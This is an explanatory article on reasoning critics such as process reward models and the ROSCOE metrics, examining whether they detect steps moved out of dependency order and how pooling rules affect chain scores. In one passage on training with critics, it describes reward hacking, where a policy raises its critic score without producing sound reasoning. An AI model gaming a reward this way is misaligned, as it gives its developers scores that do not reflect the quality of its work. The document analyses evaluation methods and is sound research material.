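# Reasoning critics that cannot see step order or the dependencies between steps

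## Critics, step scores and the order of steps

A reasoning critic is a learned model or automatic metric that scores a chain of reasoning, which is the sequence of written steps a language model produces before its final answer. The score should track how good the reasoning is. Developers use it to choose among several answers to one question, or to train the model that writes the answers. Many papers call the critic a "verifier" or "scorer".

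The order of reasoning steps matters because a step can only use results that have already been stated. Some critics are order-blind, meaning that they give a chain the same or nearly the same score when its steps are rearranged so that the argument no longer makes sense. The cause may be how the critic scores each step, how it combines the step scores, or what it learned during training, and a fix for one of these can do nothing for another.

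### Reward models and their uses

Most learned critics follow one of two designs, which Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution and is trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) expresses the PRM's score for a step as the probability that the step is valid given the question and all the steps before it. The question and all steps up to a given point form the prefix.

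Step labels are harder to obtain than answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used 800,000 human labels, paid for by OpenAI, each marking a step as positive, negative or neutral. A cheaper substitute is the Monte Carlo label, which records how often many continuations sampled from a step reach the right answer. Some critics need no special training. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a language model to act as an auditor, gives it the problem, the numbered steps and the proposed answer, and has it mark every step +1, 0 or −1.

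A PRM scores each step, but its user usually wants one score for the whole chain. The pooling rule is the function that combines the step scores into a chain score. Common choices are the product, minimum, mean, sum and last score. Lambert also lists a weighted sum that favours later steps.

The simplest use of a chain score is best-of-N selection, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and the solution their best PRM ranked first was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems. The other main use is reinforcement learning, which trains the model that writes the chains, called the policy, to earn a higher reward. In Uesato and colleagues' PRM version, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step and the PRM picked the best, until the chain reached a final answer.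 They then trained the policy on the resulting chains. More generally, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as a sum of step rewards, each calculated from the prefix that ends at that step.

A critic that cannot see step order probably does less harm when it chooses among finished solutions than when it is used to train the policy. In selection, it can only choose from what the policy already writes, and language models seldom state a total before working out its parts. Training, however, changes what the policy writes. If an argument with its steps scrambled scores as high as a sound one, the reward does not penalize disorder, and the policy may lose sound order as it learns other ways to raise its score. This allows reward hacking, which means gaining a high score from a critic without doing what the score was meant to measure.

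### Three steps in six orders

Suppose a school buys four pens at 3 each and two books at 5 each, and a model works out the bill in three steps. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12. The books cost 2 × 5 = 10. The total is 12 + 10 = 22.

The total step depends on the pens step and the books step because it uses their results. Those two steps depend only on the question, so either can go first. The three steps can be arranged in six orders, and only the two that put the total last satisfy the dependencies. Swapping pens and books is an allowed reordering because every step still comes after the steps it depends on. Moving the total earlier is a breaking reordering because at least one step then comes before a step it depends on.

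The number of valid orders depends on how the steps rely on one another. If each of ten steps builds on the one before, only one of the 3,628,800 possible orders is valid. If nine of the steps are separate calculations and the tenth adds up their results, one order in ten is valid. A random shuffle will almost certainly break the first argument but has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the second valid, so experiments that treat every shuffled argument as broken can mislabel valid ones.

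A critic that scores each step in isolation might give 0.9 to the pens, 0.8 to the books and 0.95 to the total. The table shows the result of applying four pooling rules to those scores in each order. The last column is a mean that counts the second position twice and the third position three times.

| Order of steps | Dependencies respected? | Product | Minimum | Mean | Later-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
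| Pens, books, total | Yes | 0.684 | 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| Books, pens, total | Yes | 0.684 | 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| Pens, total, books | No | 0.684 | 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.867 |
| Books, total, pens | No | 0.684 | 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| Total, pens, books | No | 0.684 | 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.858 |
| Total, books, pens | No | 0.684 | 0.8 | 0.883 | 0.875 |

The product, minimum and mean are symmetric functions, so if the step scores are fixed, they give a sound chain and a scrambled version of it the same score. The later-weighted mean does change with the order, but it is no better at evaluating reasoning. It gives 0.900 to the broken chain, which runs books, total, pens, and 0.892 to the original, because it depends on the positions of the high step scores and ignores the dependencies between steps.

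### How a critic comes to be order-blind

The most obvious cause is scoring each step in isolation. The line "12 + 10 = 22" is true arithmetic in any position, so a critic that sees only that line has no basis for scoring it lower when it comes first. A pooling rule cannot restore the missing information, because it receives only the scores and perhaps the positions of the steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The second condition cannot be applied to a step in isolation. The paper also attaches correctness labels to prefixes, because steps after an error inherit it, and it is then unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself.

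A critic with a symmetric pooling rule can still be sensitive to step order. The table shows otherwise only because its step scores were fixed. If the critic calculates each score from the prefix, a step can get a different score when it moves, and a symmetric rule will carry that change into the chain score. Suppose a prefix-based critic gives the total step 0.95 when it follows the pens and books steps, but 0.3 when it opens the chain with two unexplained numbers. If the other scores don't change, the product falls from 0.684 to 0.216, the minimum from 0.8 to 0.3 and the mean from 0.883 to 0.667. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) defines mean aggregation and position invariance separately. A PRM is "mean-aggregated" if its chain score is the average of step rewards, each of which may depend on everything up to that step. It is "position-invariant" only if the chain score stays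 the same under every dependency-preserving permutation, and a mean-aggregated PRM can fail that condition.

Pooling step scores into a chain score can still hide evidence of a broken order that prefix-based scoring has detected. Suppose the score for the misplaced total drops only from 0.95 to 0.85. The books step, at 0.8, is still the lowest, so the minimum does not change, while the product falls to 0.612. The mean dilutes the effect of a single low score. In a chain of forty steps, one step that falls from 0.95 to 0.15 lowers the mean by 0.02, a gap that ordinary noise between two solutions could easily cover.

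The remaining cause is that a critic may receive the whole prefix in order but have learned to make little use of the order. This is harder to spot from a description of the system. The solutions in ordinary training data are mostly in a sensible order, so a critic can fit the labels by checking arithmetic and matching numbers. Outcome labels make the problem worse, because a scrambled solution that still contains the right final answer would get the same label as the original.

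In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) report evidence that language models can use reasoning steps without relying on their order, although they tested models that extract answers, not critics. They randomly shuffled the lines of reasoning chains written by three models, then made each model answer immediately from its own shuffled chain. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems with ten chains each, shuffling hardly changed accuracy. It stayed at 78.0 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, fell from 91.3 to 90.9 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, and rose from 88.7 to 89.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. With no chain at all, the three models scored 0, 4 and 0 percent, so they were clearly using the chains but did not need the lines in order. Shuffling had just as little effect on a version of OLMo that had only been through pretraining, so Chen and colleagues attribute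 this behavior to pretraining rather than to later training for reasoning.

According to their abstract, shuffling lines lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but their own results on CodeElo, a programming benchmark, show larger drops: 9.6 points for OLMo, 6.9 for GPT-OSS and 2.5 for DeepSeek. The mathematics result is less surprising than it looks because a finished chain usually states its answer, and a model can find it without following the argument. Judging whether the argument works is a different task. The experiment does show that a model with access to order may not use it, so testing whether a prefix-reading critic depends on order requires moving the steps and checking whether its scores change.

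A test of that kind should record the step scores as well as the chain score. If a reordering that breaks the dependencies between steps changes the step scores but not the chain score, the fault is in the rule that pools the step scores. If the step scores don't change either, the problem arises before pooling, and checking the critic's input will show whether it included the earlier steps.

### When multiplying step scores is sound

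Multiplying step scores is a natural way to pool them, because a chain is correct only if all its steps are. This usually assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the textbook formula, in which N steps that each fail independently with probability ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N. With ten steps and a 10 percent failure rate, that is about 0.35.

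However, steps in one argument are rarely independent. Suppose the pens step and the books step are each right with probability 0.8, and the only possible error is that the model misreads the price list, which makes both steps wrong. The probability that both are right is then also 0.8. Multiplying the separate probabilities counts the same risk twice and gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The general rule of probability needs no independence:

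P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the pens step is right, the model has read the price list correctly, so the books step must be right too. The product of conditional probabilities is therefore 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is correct. Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If each step is right with probability 0.8 but the two never fail together, both are right with probability 0.6. Multiplying the two step probabilities gives 0.64, while the conditional product gives the correct figure, 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

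Errors clustered in the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines. The rate of state-tracking errors (losing track of the current state of a problem) was 3.1 percent after a correct step and 8.9 percent after a faulty one. If each step depends only on the one before, these rates imply an overall error rate of about 3.3 percent. Over twenty steps, multiplying step scores as if they were independent then gives a 0.51 chance of no errors, while using the conditional rates gives 0.53, a small difference. The independence assumption causes a serious error when steps share a single point of failure, as with the price list, and a measured correlation between neighbouring steps may not capture that.

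Whether it is valid to multiply a PRM's scores depends on what they estimate. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, define a step score as the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, and therefore multiply the scores. They point out that this definition fits the data of Lightman and colleagues, whose labels stop at the first incorrect step, so the critic is trained only on steps whose predecessors are all correct. Lightman and colleagues also described their chain score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculated it by multiplying the step scores.

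Uesato and colleagues used a different label, which marks whether the steps so far are correct. Once a major mistake occurs, every later step counts as incorrect. A score trained on these labels therefore already covers the whole prefix. If the conditional probabilities for the pens, the books and the total are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the matching scores for "correct so far" are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.684. The last score is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying all three scores gives 0.443, which is too low because it counts the risk in the pens step three times and the risk in the books step twice.

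With Monte Carlo labels, a step's score has a third meaning, the chance that the solution will eventually succeed. This forecast can differ sharply from the step's correctness. Fadeeva and colleagues give the example of a step that merely restates the problem, which is correct but leaves the solver no closer to an answer. Multiplying these forecasts has no probabilistic justification. If the chance of success is 0.9 after every step, a three-step solution scores 0.729, and the same solution with each step split in two scores 0.531. Conditional correctness avoids this problem in principle, because the probabilities for the two halves of a step multiply to the probability for the whole step, though Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against longer solutions in practice.

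Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) showed the same contrast formally in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. If the step scores are perfect labels of correctness, their product and their minimum both equal 1 exactly when the solution is right, but if the scores are estimates of eventual success, both are biased. Their experiments largely agreed with this analysis. The product did poorly in every setting where the scores were estimates of success. Where the scores came from a PRM trained on human labels, the product came close to the minimum, which was the best rule overall.

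Conditional probabilities do not by themselves make a critic sensitive to order. The rule above gives the same probability that three statements are all true, whichever statement comes first. A critic that judged only whether each statement is true, given that the earlier ones are, could apply the rule correctly and still give all six orders of the pens-and-books chain the same score. Whether a critic is sensitive to order depends on what it judges about each step. In *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a verifier accepts a step if it is a valid inference from the problem and the preceding steps, assuming those are correct. Under that definition, the verifier rejects a total that appears before its parts, even though 22 is the right number.

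### What a good critic does when steps move

A good critic should give a steady score when steps are reordered in allowed ways, and a lower one when the new order breaks a dependency between steps. For the school's bill, the two orders that end with the total should score the same or nearly the same, and the other four should score lower.

A critic can easily meet either half of this standard alone. One that gives every chain 0.5 is steady, and so is the critic in the table, whose product is 0.684 in every row. Another critic might learn that lines with large totals and the word "therefore" belong near the end, and mark down any chain that departs from the familiar layout. It would catch most scrambled arguments, but it would also mark down a student who priced the books before the pens. The position-invariance condition of Shihab and colleagues tests for steadiness, so a critic can satisfy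 it without being able to recognise a broken chain.

Testing both halves requires some knowledge of which steps depend on which, and distance from the original order is an imperfect substitute. *CRoS* (2026), for instance, permutes the lines of a chain and keeps only permutations whose Kendall rank correlation with the original, a measure of how many pairs remain in the same relative order, falls below a threshold. In a long chain whose steps depend closely on each other, a low correlation nearly always means a broken argument. But in the pens-and-books chain, swapping pens and books reverses one pair of steps, and so does swapping books and total. Both orders therefore have a correlation of one third with the original, although only the first is allowed.

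The standard applies to steps that the chain presents as following from what came before. Step-by-step solutions normally read this way, and *Verify to Amplify* defines a valid step this way. But people often state a conclusion first, and "The total is 22, because the pens cost 12 and the books cost 10" is a good explanation. When a chain openly states a result before justifying it, the result is a claim not yet supported, and a critic would be wrong to mark it down for its position alone.

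## ROSCOE: scoring a chain by averaging its steps

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI introduced ROSCOE, a suite of 18 automatic metrics for written reasoning. Its formulas are simple enough that we can work out by hand how moving steps affects the scores. Most of the metrics measure how closely the steps resemble the problem, each other or a human-written solution, then take the mean, minimum or maximum of the results. Because of their formulas, 13 of the metrics cannot detect ordering problems. Of the metrics that work without a human-written solution, only one clearly detects them in the paper's own tests. Yet the paper calls ROSCOE unique in, among other things, "identifying ordering issues in the reasoning narrative".

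### From embeddings to a chain score

ROSCOE relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings measures how close they are, from −1 to 1. For a step hᵢ and a problem made up of sentences sⱼ, the alignment score is:

align(hᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

In words, the formula finds the problem sentence most similar to the step and rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1. Faithfulness-Step is the mean of these scores over the n steps:

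Faithfulness-Step = [align(h₁) + … + align(hₙ)] / n

If the pens, books and total steps in the school's bill have highest cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, their alignment scores are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7. The chain's score is the mean, 0.817, in all six orders of the steps. ROSCOE embeds each step separately, so moving a step changes neither its score nor the mean.

The step that gives the total scores lowest here because its result does not appear in the question, as is true of most steps that work something out. One of the paper's examples comes from ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles: Gary is red, all red things are nice, so Gary is nice. The argument is sound, but its Faithfulness-Step score of 0.740 is the lowest of any undamaged chain in that set because the conclusion lowers the average.

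Repetition-Step looks for a step that paraphrases an earlier one:

Repetition-Step = [1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / 2, over all pairs with j < i

The most similar pair alone determines the score. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the condition j < i only avoids comparing the same pair twice. Every permutation of the steps contains the same pairs and therefore gets the same score.

### Which metrics can respond to order

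Golovneva and colleagues divide the metrics into four families: semantic alignment (ten metrics), semantic similarity (three), logical inference (two) and language coherence (three). Eleven of the 18 need only the problem and the chain, while the other seven also need a human-written reference solution.

Nine of the ten alignment metrics take a mean, minimum or maximum over separately scored steps, so reordering the steps cannot change them. Missing Step, for example, uses the score of the reference step whose best match in the chain is weakest. Repetition-Step and three metrics from the other families are unaffected by order for the same reason. Source-Consistency uses the highest probability that any step contradicts any sentence of the problem. Grammar averages a grammaticality score over the steps, and Perplexity-Step averages how poorly GPT-2 Large, a small language model, predicts the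 words of each step from the earlier words in that step.

The other five can change when steps move, though not necessarily because an argument has broken:

- **Perplexity-Chain** also measures how predictable the words are, but GPT-2 receives all the previous steps as context. A total that appears before its parts may be harder to predict.
- **Info-Chain** compares one embedding of the whole chain with one embedding of the whole problem. The embedding model reads the words in sequence, so a new order generally produces a different embedding. Nothing in the formula makes the score fall when the order is bad.
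- **Semantic Coverage-Chain** makes the same comparison with the reference solution.
- **Self-Consistency** looks for the pair of steps most likely to contradict each other. The model that estimates this treats its two inputs differently, and the order of the steps decides which input is which. Contradiction itself works both ways, so a change in the score reflects a quirk of the model. No line of the school's bill contradicts another in any order.
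- **Repetition-Token** averages how well the words of a later step match those of an earlier one. A short step that follows a longer version of itself matches almost completely, but if the longer step comes second, many of its words have no match.

### Damaging chains on purpose

To test the metrics, Golovneva and colleagues took human-written chains from six datasets and damaged half of them using 12 rules, such as repeating, removing or negating a step, or changing a number. Two of the rules move whole steps. "Shuffle steps" turns steps 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, 2, for example, and "swap a step" turns them into 2, 1, 3. The paper reports results for these two rules on four datasets: EntailmentBank (science explanations), MATH (competition problems), AQUA (algebra word problems) and ProofWriter.

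Neither rule accounts for dependencies between steps. One EntailmentBank chain in the paper begins with the facts that Earth is a celestial object and that a star is one. Swapping them doesn't affect the reasoning, but the test would label the result as an error. The experiment therefore measures whether a metric detects a departure from the original order, but doesn't measure whether it accepts a valid reordering.

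The paper reports each result as Somers' D, a rank correlation. For an intact chain and a damaged chain picked at random, it is the probability that the intact one scores higher minus the probability that the damaged one does. A value of 1 means the metric separates the two groups perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If there are no ties, a value of 0.15 means the intact chain scores higher about 57 percent of the time.

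The table shows the results for shuffled steps. Its metrics need no reference solution, and those that use embeddings get them from a model that Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose.

| Metric | Can the formula respond to order? | EntailmentBank | MATH | ProofWriter | AQUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step | No | 0.093 | −0.031 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Faithfulness-Token | No | 0.055 | −0.004 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
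| Info-Step | No | 0.053 | −0.021 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Repetition-Step | No | 0.135 | −0.019 | −0.007 | −0.094 |
| Source-Consistency | No | 0.150 | −0.002 | −0.044 | −0.087 |
| Perplexity-Step | No | 0.143 | −0.016 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Repetition-Token | Yes | 0.171 | 0.023 | −0.002 | −0.062 |
| Self-Consistency | Yes | 0.129 | −0.014 | −0.022 | 0.019 |
| Perplexity-Chain | Yes | −0.006 | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.021 |
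| Info-Chain | Yes | 0.937 | 0.746 | 0.330 | 0.463 |

Grammar, the remaining metric that needs no reference, stayed within 0.05 of zero on all four datasets. For swapped steps, Info-Chain scored 0.672, 0.530, 0.246 and 0.315, and no other metric scored above 0.11.

Some metrics that cannot respond to order still have correlations of around 0.14 on EntailmentBank, and the paper marks three of these as statistically significant. The damaged and intact halves contain different chains, so they may differ in ways other than step order. For instance, chains with a single step cannot be shuffled, which could make the damaged ones longer on average. Since correlations of this size can occur on this dataset without any sensitivity to order, Repetition-Token's 0.171 is unimpressive.

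### Where Info-Chain's sensitivity comes from

Info-Chain's results depend on fine-tuning the embedding model. For shuffled EntailmentBank chains, its correlations were 0.068 and −0.019 with two off-the-shelf models, compared with 0.937 after fine-tuning. On MATH, they were 0.106 and 0.034, compared with 0.746. All three models received the words in order, but only the fine-tuned one had learned to make much use of that order.

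The fine-tuning used contrastive learning, which trained the model to embed a problem close to its reference solution and far from a damaged version of that solution. Golovneva and colleagues made the damaged versions with the same rules they later used for testing, although they kept the training and test examples separate. Info-Chain's score therefore shows that it can recognise familiar kinds of damage in new chains. It may have learned the usual layout of a solution, and nothing in its training would have taught it to accept a harmless swap.

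A reference solution makes the test much easier. Semantic Coverage-Chain scored at least 0.999 for shuffled steps on all four datasets. But every intact chain in this test is identical to its reference, so any metric that registers a change of order will separate intact chains from shuffled ones. Two older metrics based on word overlap illustrate this. On shuffled EntailmentBank chains, ROUGE-1, which counts single words, scored exactly 0, while ROUGE-L, which matches words in the same sequence, scored 1. ROUGE-L would also penalize a student for pricing the books before the pens if the reference did the reverse, even though either order is valid.

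### What the headline figures leave out

The paper's main results table reports only the highest correlation that any metric in a family achieved on each dataset for any kind of damage. The alignment family's 0.919 on EntailmentBank comes from Repetition-Token on repeated steps, while the family's best result for shuffled steps is the 0.171 in the table above. The language coherence family gets 0.604 for detecting bad grammar, but its best result for shuffling is 0.143, from a metric that cannot respond to order. A family can therefore miss one type of error entirely without lowering its figure in the main table. The appendices report every metric and rule separately.

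Golovneva and colleagues also cite order to explain why ROSCOE does worse on ProofWriter. They write that ProofWriter chains can combine facts and rules in no particular order and still reach the right answer, which makes it hard for ROSCOE "to evaluate the steps in sequence". This may explain why Info-Chain detects shuffled ProofWriter chains poorly, since there is less of a standard order to learn. It does not explain the lower headline figures for the alignment family (0.763) and the similarity family (0.624), because those come from Faithfulness-Step on irrelevant added steps and Repetition-Step on repeated ones, and neither metric evaluates steps in sequence. A more likely reason for the similarity figure is that sound ProofWriter chains already repeat themselves. In the paper's example, the rule "if something is round then it eats the cow" appears twice because the argument uses it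 twice.

The researchers also tested ROSCOE against human judgement. Five expert annotators rated chains that language models had written for five datasets covering grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. They scored each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and coherence, and checked its steps for specific errors. They were not asked directly whether the steps were in a workable order. The closest measures were the coherence score and a question about logic, which covered conclusions without enough support.

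The fine-tuned Info-Chain did not predict the coherence marks. Its correlations with them ranged from −0.197 to 0.089 across the five datasets, and none was statistically significant. These results give no reason to treat success on artificial shuffles as evidence that a metric can judge coherence in real model output. They also do not prove that Info-Chain would miss a badly ordered chain, because coherence involves much more than order and models seldom write their steps out of order.

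### What ReCEval changed

A few months later, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, proposed metrics that take earlier steps into account. They split each step into premises and a conclusion, and one metric checks whether the premises support the conclusion. Another checks the conclusion against the problem and all earlier conclusions. A third measures information gain, which is how much a step raises the log-probability that a language model assigns to the chain's final answer, given the steps before it:

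gain(i) = log P(answer | steps 1 to i) − log P(answer | steps 1 to i − 1)

Each metric gives the chain the score of its worst step. The last two metrics depend on earlier steps, so reordering the steps can change this minimum. If the chain for the school's bill starts with the total, it has already stated the answer, so the pens and books steps that follow should add almost no information and the minimum should fall.

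Prasad and colleagues define a correct step as a valid inference from the information available so far, but the check against earlier conclusions tests only for contradictions. A total that comes before its parts contradicts nothing, so it passes. Giving the metric more context made little difference to how well it detected swaps. Its correlation was 0.14 with one preceding step, 0.17 with two and 0.16 with all of them.

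On a harder version of the EntailmentBank test, ReCEval's best correctness metric scored 0.39 for swaps, against 0.22 for the best ROSCOE metric. These swaps exchange a conclusion with its own premises, for example by reversing "moons orbit planets and Earth is a planet, so the moon orbits Earth." The metrics that compare premises with the conclusion inside a step scored highest, at 0.38 and 0.39, while the check against earlier conclusions scored 0.22. On the original ROSCOE swaps, ReCEval's correctness metrics reached 0.64, but information gain, its most explicitly sequential metric, scored only 0.10. ReCEval can therefore detect some misplaced statements, but information gain contributes little to this.

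Prasad and colleagues also tried replacing their specialised models with a prompted language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and got similar results on 50 chains. *ReScorer*, which evaluates the reasons language models give when they classify products, used ROSCOE alongside a prompted model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which checked the output of the first Claude. It is unclear how many developers still use embedding-based scores. Trained PRMs now handle much of the scoring of chains, but many of them still pool their step scores with symmetric rules.

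## How published process reward models combine step scores

Unlike most ROSCOE metrics, process reward models normally read the earlier steps when they score a new one. In a sample of fourteen critics published between 2023 and 2026, all either do this or read the whole solution, so moving a step can change any of their chain scores. However, ten of the fourteen take the product or the minimum of their step scores, so a broken order affects the chain score only if it changes the step scores themselves. How often that happens cannot be determined from a description of the critic.

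The sample consists of well-known models and recent papers, so its proportions may not hold for PRMs in general. No wider census of pooling rules appears to exist. Zheng (2026) compares rules on seven critics in *StrictPRMBench* but describes the work as "not a prevalence study".

### What each pooling rule assumes

*Checking reasoning steps*, a programming tutorial from the research nonprofit Ought, builds a critic simple enough to show how the rules differ. The example problem is to find how many cookies each of 16 people gets from 8 dozen. The solution has four steps: 8 dozen cookies, 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6, and a final line stating the answer. For each step, the program gives a language model the question and the solution so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest step is correct, assuming that the previous ones are. The model gives the four steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57,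 0.51 and 0.83 of being correct. Ought describes the checks as independent because each is a separate request to the model, but every request includes the earlier steps.

All four steps are correct, but the product of their scores is only 0.18. The minimum is 0.51, the mean is 0.67, and the last score is 0.83.

Multiplying the step scores is valid here because Ought asks for the conditional probabilities that the product requires. The result is low because the model is not confident about simple arithmetic.

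Taking the minimum assumes that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. This prevents many scores slightly below 1 from multiplying into a low total, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A solution with one step at 0.51 and the rest higher ties with one in which every step scores 0.51. The rule also requires scores to be comparable across steps. If a critic always scores division steps low, it may rate a correct division below an incorrect addition.

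With the mean, high-scoring steps can offset low-scoring ones. That is reasonable for measuring the share of correct steps, but one error is enough to invalidate a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean selected answers slightly better than the minimum, but still adopted the minimum because it better fits the logic of mathematical reasoning.

The last step's score is a sensible score for the whole chain only if the critic has taken the whole solution into account by the time it reaches that step. Using the last score also makes the chain score depend on the order of the steps. If the total moves to the front of the school's bill, the chain score becomes the score of the pens step or the books step, whichever is now last.

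Some papers use other rules. *Grounding the Score* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. It also tests a "streak" score, in which each correct step adds the length of the current run of correct steps and each wrong step subtracts one. Before rescaling, two correct steps followed by a wrong one score 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, while correct, wrong, correct scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The streak score depends on order, but it rewards any unbroken run of correct steps, whether or not they depend on one another.

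### Fourteen critics

Most PRMs are language models with a small classifier that produces a score at the end of each step. The table below assumes that all critics of this type base the score on the prefix, following the definition in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). Other critics write out a judgement before giving a verdict. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a written PRM of this kind to answer "Yes" only if every step passes.

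The critics differ more in where their labels come from. Math-Shepherd, OmegaPRM and the RLHFlow models are trained on Monte Carlo labels, and *SCAN* (2025) tries to remove the noise from such labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) filtered the data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40 percent of the data.

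Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, used a language-model judge that could see the correct answer, and *SPARE* (2025) labels steps using a reference solution. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains written critics without ground-truth labels, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces uPRM, which uses no step labels. EurusPRM and LCA, Jia and colleagues' critic, learn to score steps from labels for whole solutions.

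| Critic | What each step score reads | Label source | Pooling rule | Can moving a step change the chain score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's PRM, trained on PRM800K (2023) | Prefix | Human | Product | Yes, if any step score changes |
| Math-Shepherd (2024) | Prefix | Monte Carlo | Minimum | Yes, if the lowest score changes |
| OmegaPRM (2024) | Prefix | Monte Carlo | Minimum | Yes, if the lowest score changes |
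| RLHFlow PRMs (2024) | Prefix | Monte Carlo | Product, chosen by evaluators | Yes, if any step score changes |
| Skywork PRMs (2024) | Prefix | Not stated | Product, chosen by evaluators | Yes, if any step score changes |
| EurusPRM (2025) | Prefix | Whole-solution labels | Product, chosen by evaluators | Yes, if any step score changes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (2025) | Prefix | Monte Carlo, filtered by a model judge | Product | Yes, if any step score changes |
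| VersaPRM (2025) | Prefix | Model judge shown the answer | Minimum | Yes, if the lowest score changes |
| SPARE (2025) | Prefix | Automatic, using a reference solution | Last | Yes, if the last score changes |
| SCAN (2025) | Prefix | Denoised Monte Carlo | Minimum | Yes, if the lowest score changes |
| Multi-domain written PRM (2025) | Whole solution, up to the first error found | Model judge | Probability of a final "Yes" | Yes, if the verdict changes |
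| ScalePRM (2025) | Whole solution | Automatic, without ground truth | Final verdict | Yes, if the verdict changes |
| LCA (2026) | Prefix | Whole-solution labels | Product | Yes, if any step score changes |
| uPRM (2026) | Prefix | None | Last | Yes, if the last score changes |

Whoever uses the critic often chooses the pooling rule, so a published accuracy figure reflects both the critic and the rule. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores for every PRM in their main comparison, including Math-Shepherd's, but Zeng and colleagues used the minimum for that model. SCAN's developers used the minimum in their main experiments, but Jia and colleagues used the product when they compared it with LCA.

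Whether a critic learns to notice step order depends partly on which steps its labels mark as mistakes. VersaPRM's judge was told to rate a step as good only if, among other things, it "fits logically within the context of the preceding steps", which would rule out a total stated before its parts. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83 percent of the chains that the judge had labelled correct. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer from the judge's prompt, agreement fell to 7 percent.

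But the judge that labeled VersaPRM's training data could mark down misplaced steps only where the data contained them, and chains written by a language model seldom do. The team also had a model create 73,829 faulty steps by rewriting correct ones. The rewrites introduced five types of error, such as factual mistakes and contradictions, but none involved moving a step. VersaPRM therefore probably saw very few examples of correct steps in the wrong order.

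### Matching the rule to the labels

Because Monte Carlo scores are forecasts, consecutive scores can reflect the same risk. Suppose only the last step of a four-step solution is difficult, and solvers get it wrong 30 percent of the time. The chance of success is 0.7 after each of the first three steps and 1 after a correct fourth step. The product of the four scores is 0.343, which counts the same risk three times. The minimum, 0.7, counts it once but still penalizes a finished solution for a risk that has passed. The last score, 1, is correct.

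Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, recommend the last score for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels for this reason. They recommend the product or minimum for PRMs with labels from humans or model judges, because those PRMs' scores are meant to describe individual steps. They tested this by picking the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of mathematics and science questions. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for six of their critics.

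| Critic | Labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RLHFlow-Deepseek | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-7B | Not stated | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
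| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |

The paper reports that the last score does "significantly better" for Monte Carlo labels across several PRMs, but its results are less clear. On the 7B model's solutions, the last score is best for the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data and for Skywork-7B, but not for the original Math-Shepherd or RLHFlow-Deepseek. On the 72B model's solutions, it is not best for any critic in the table. The advice for human and judge labels is better supported, since the last score comes third in all four comparisons.

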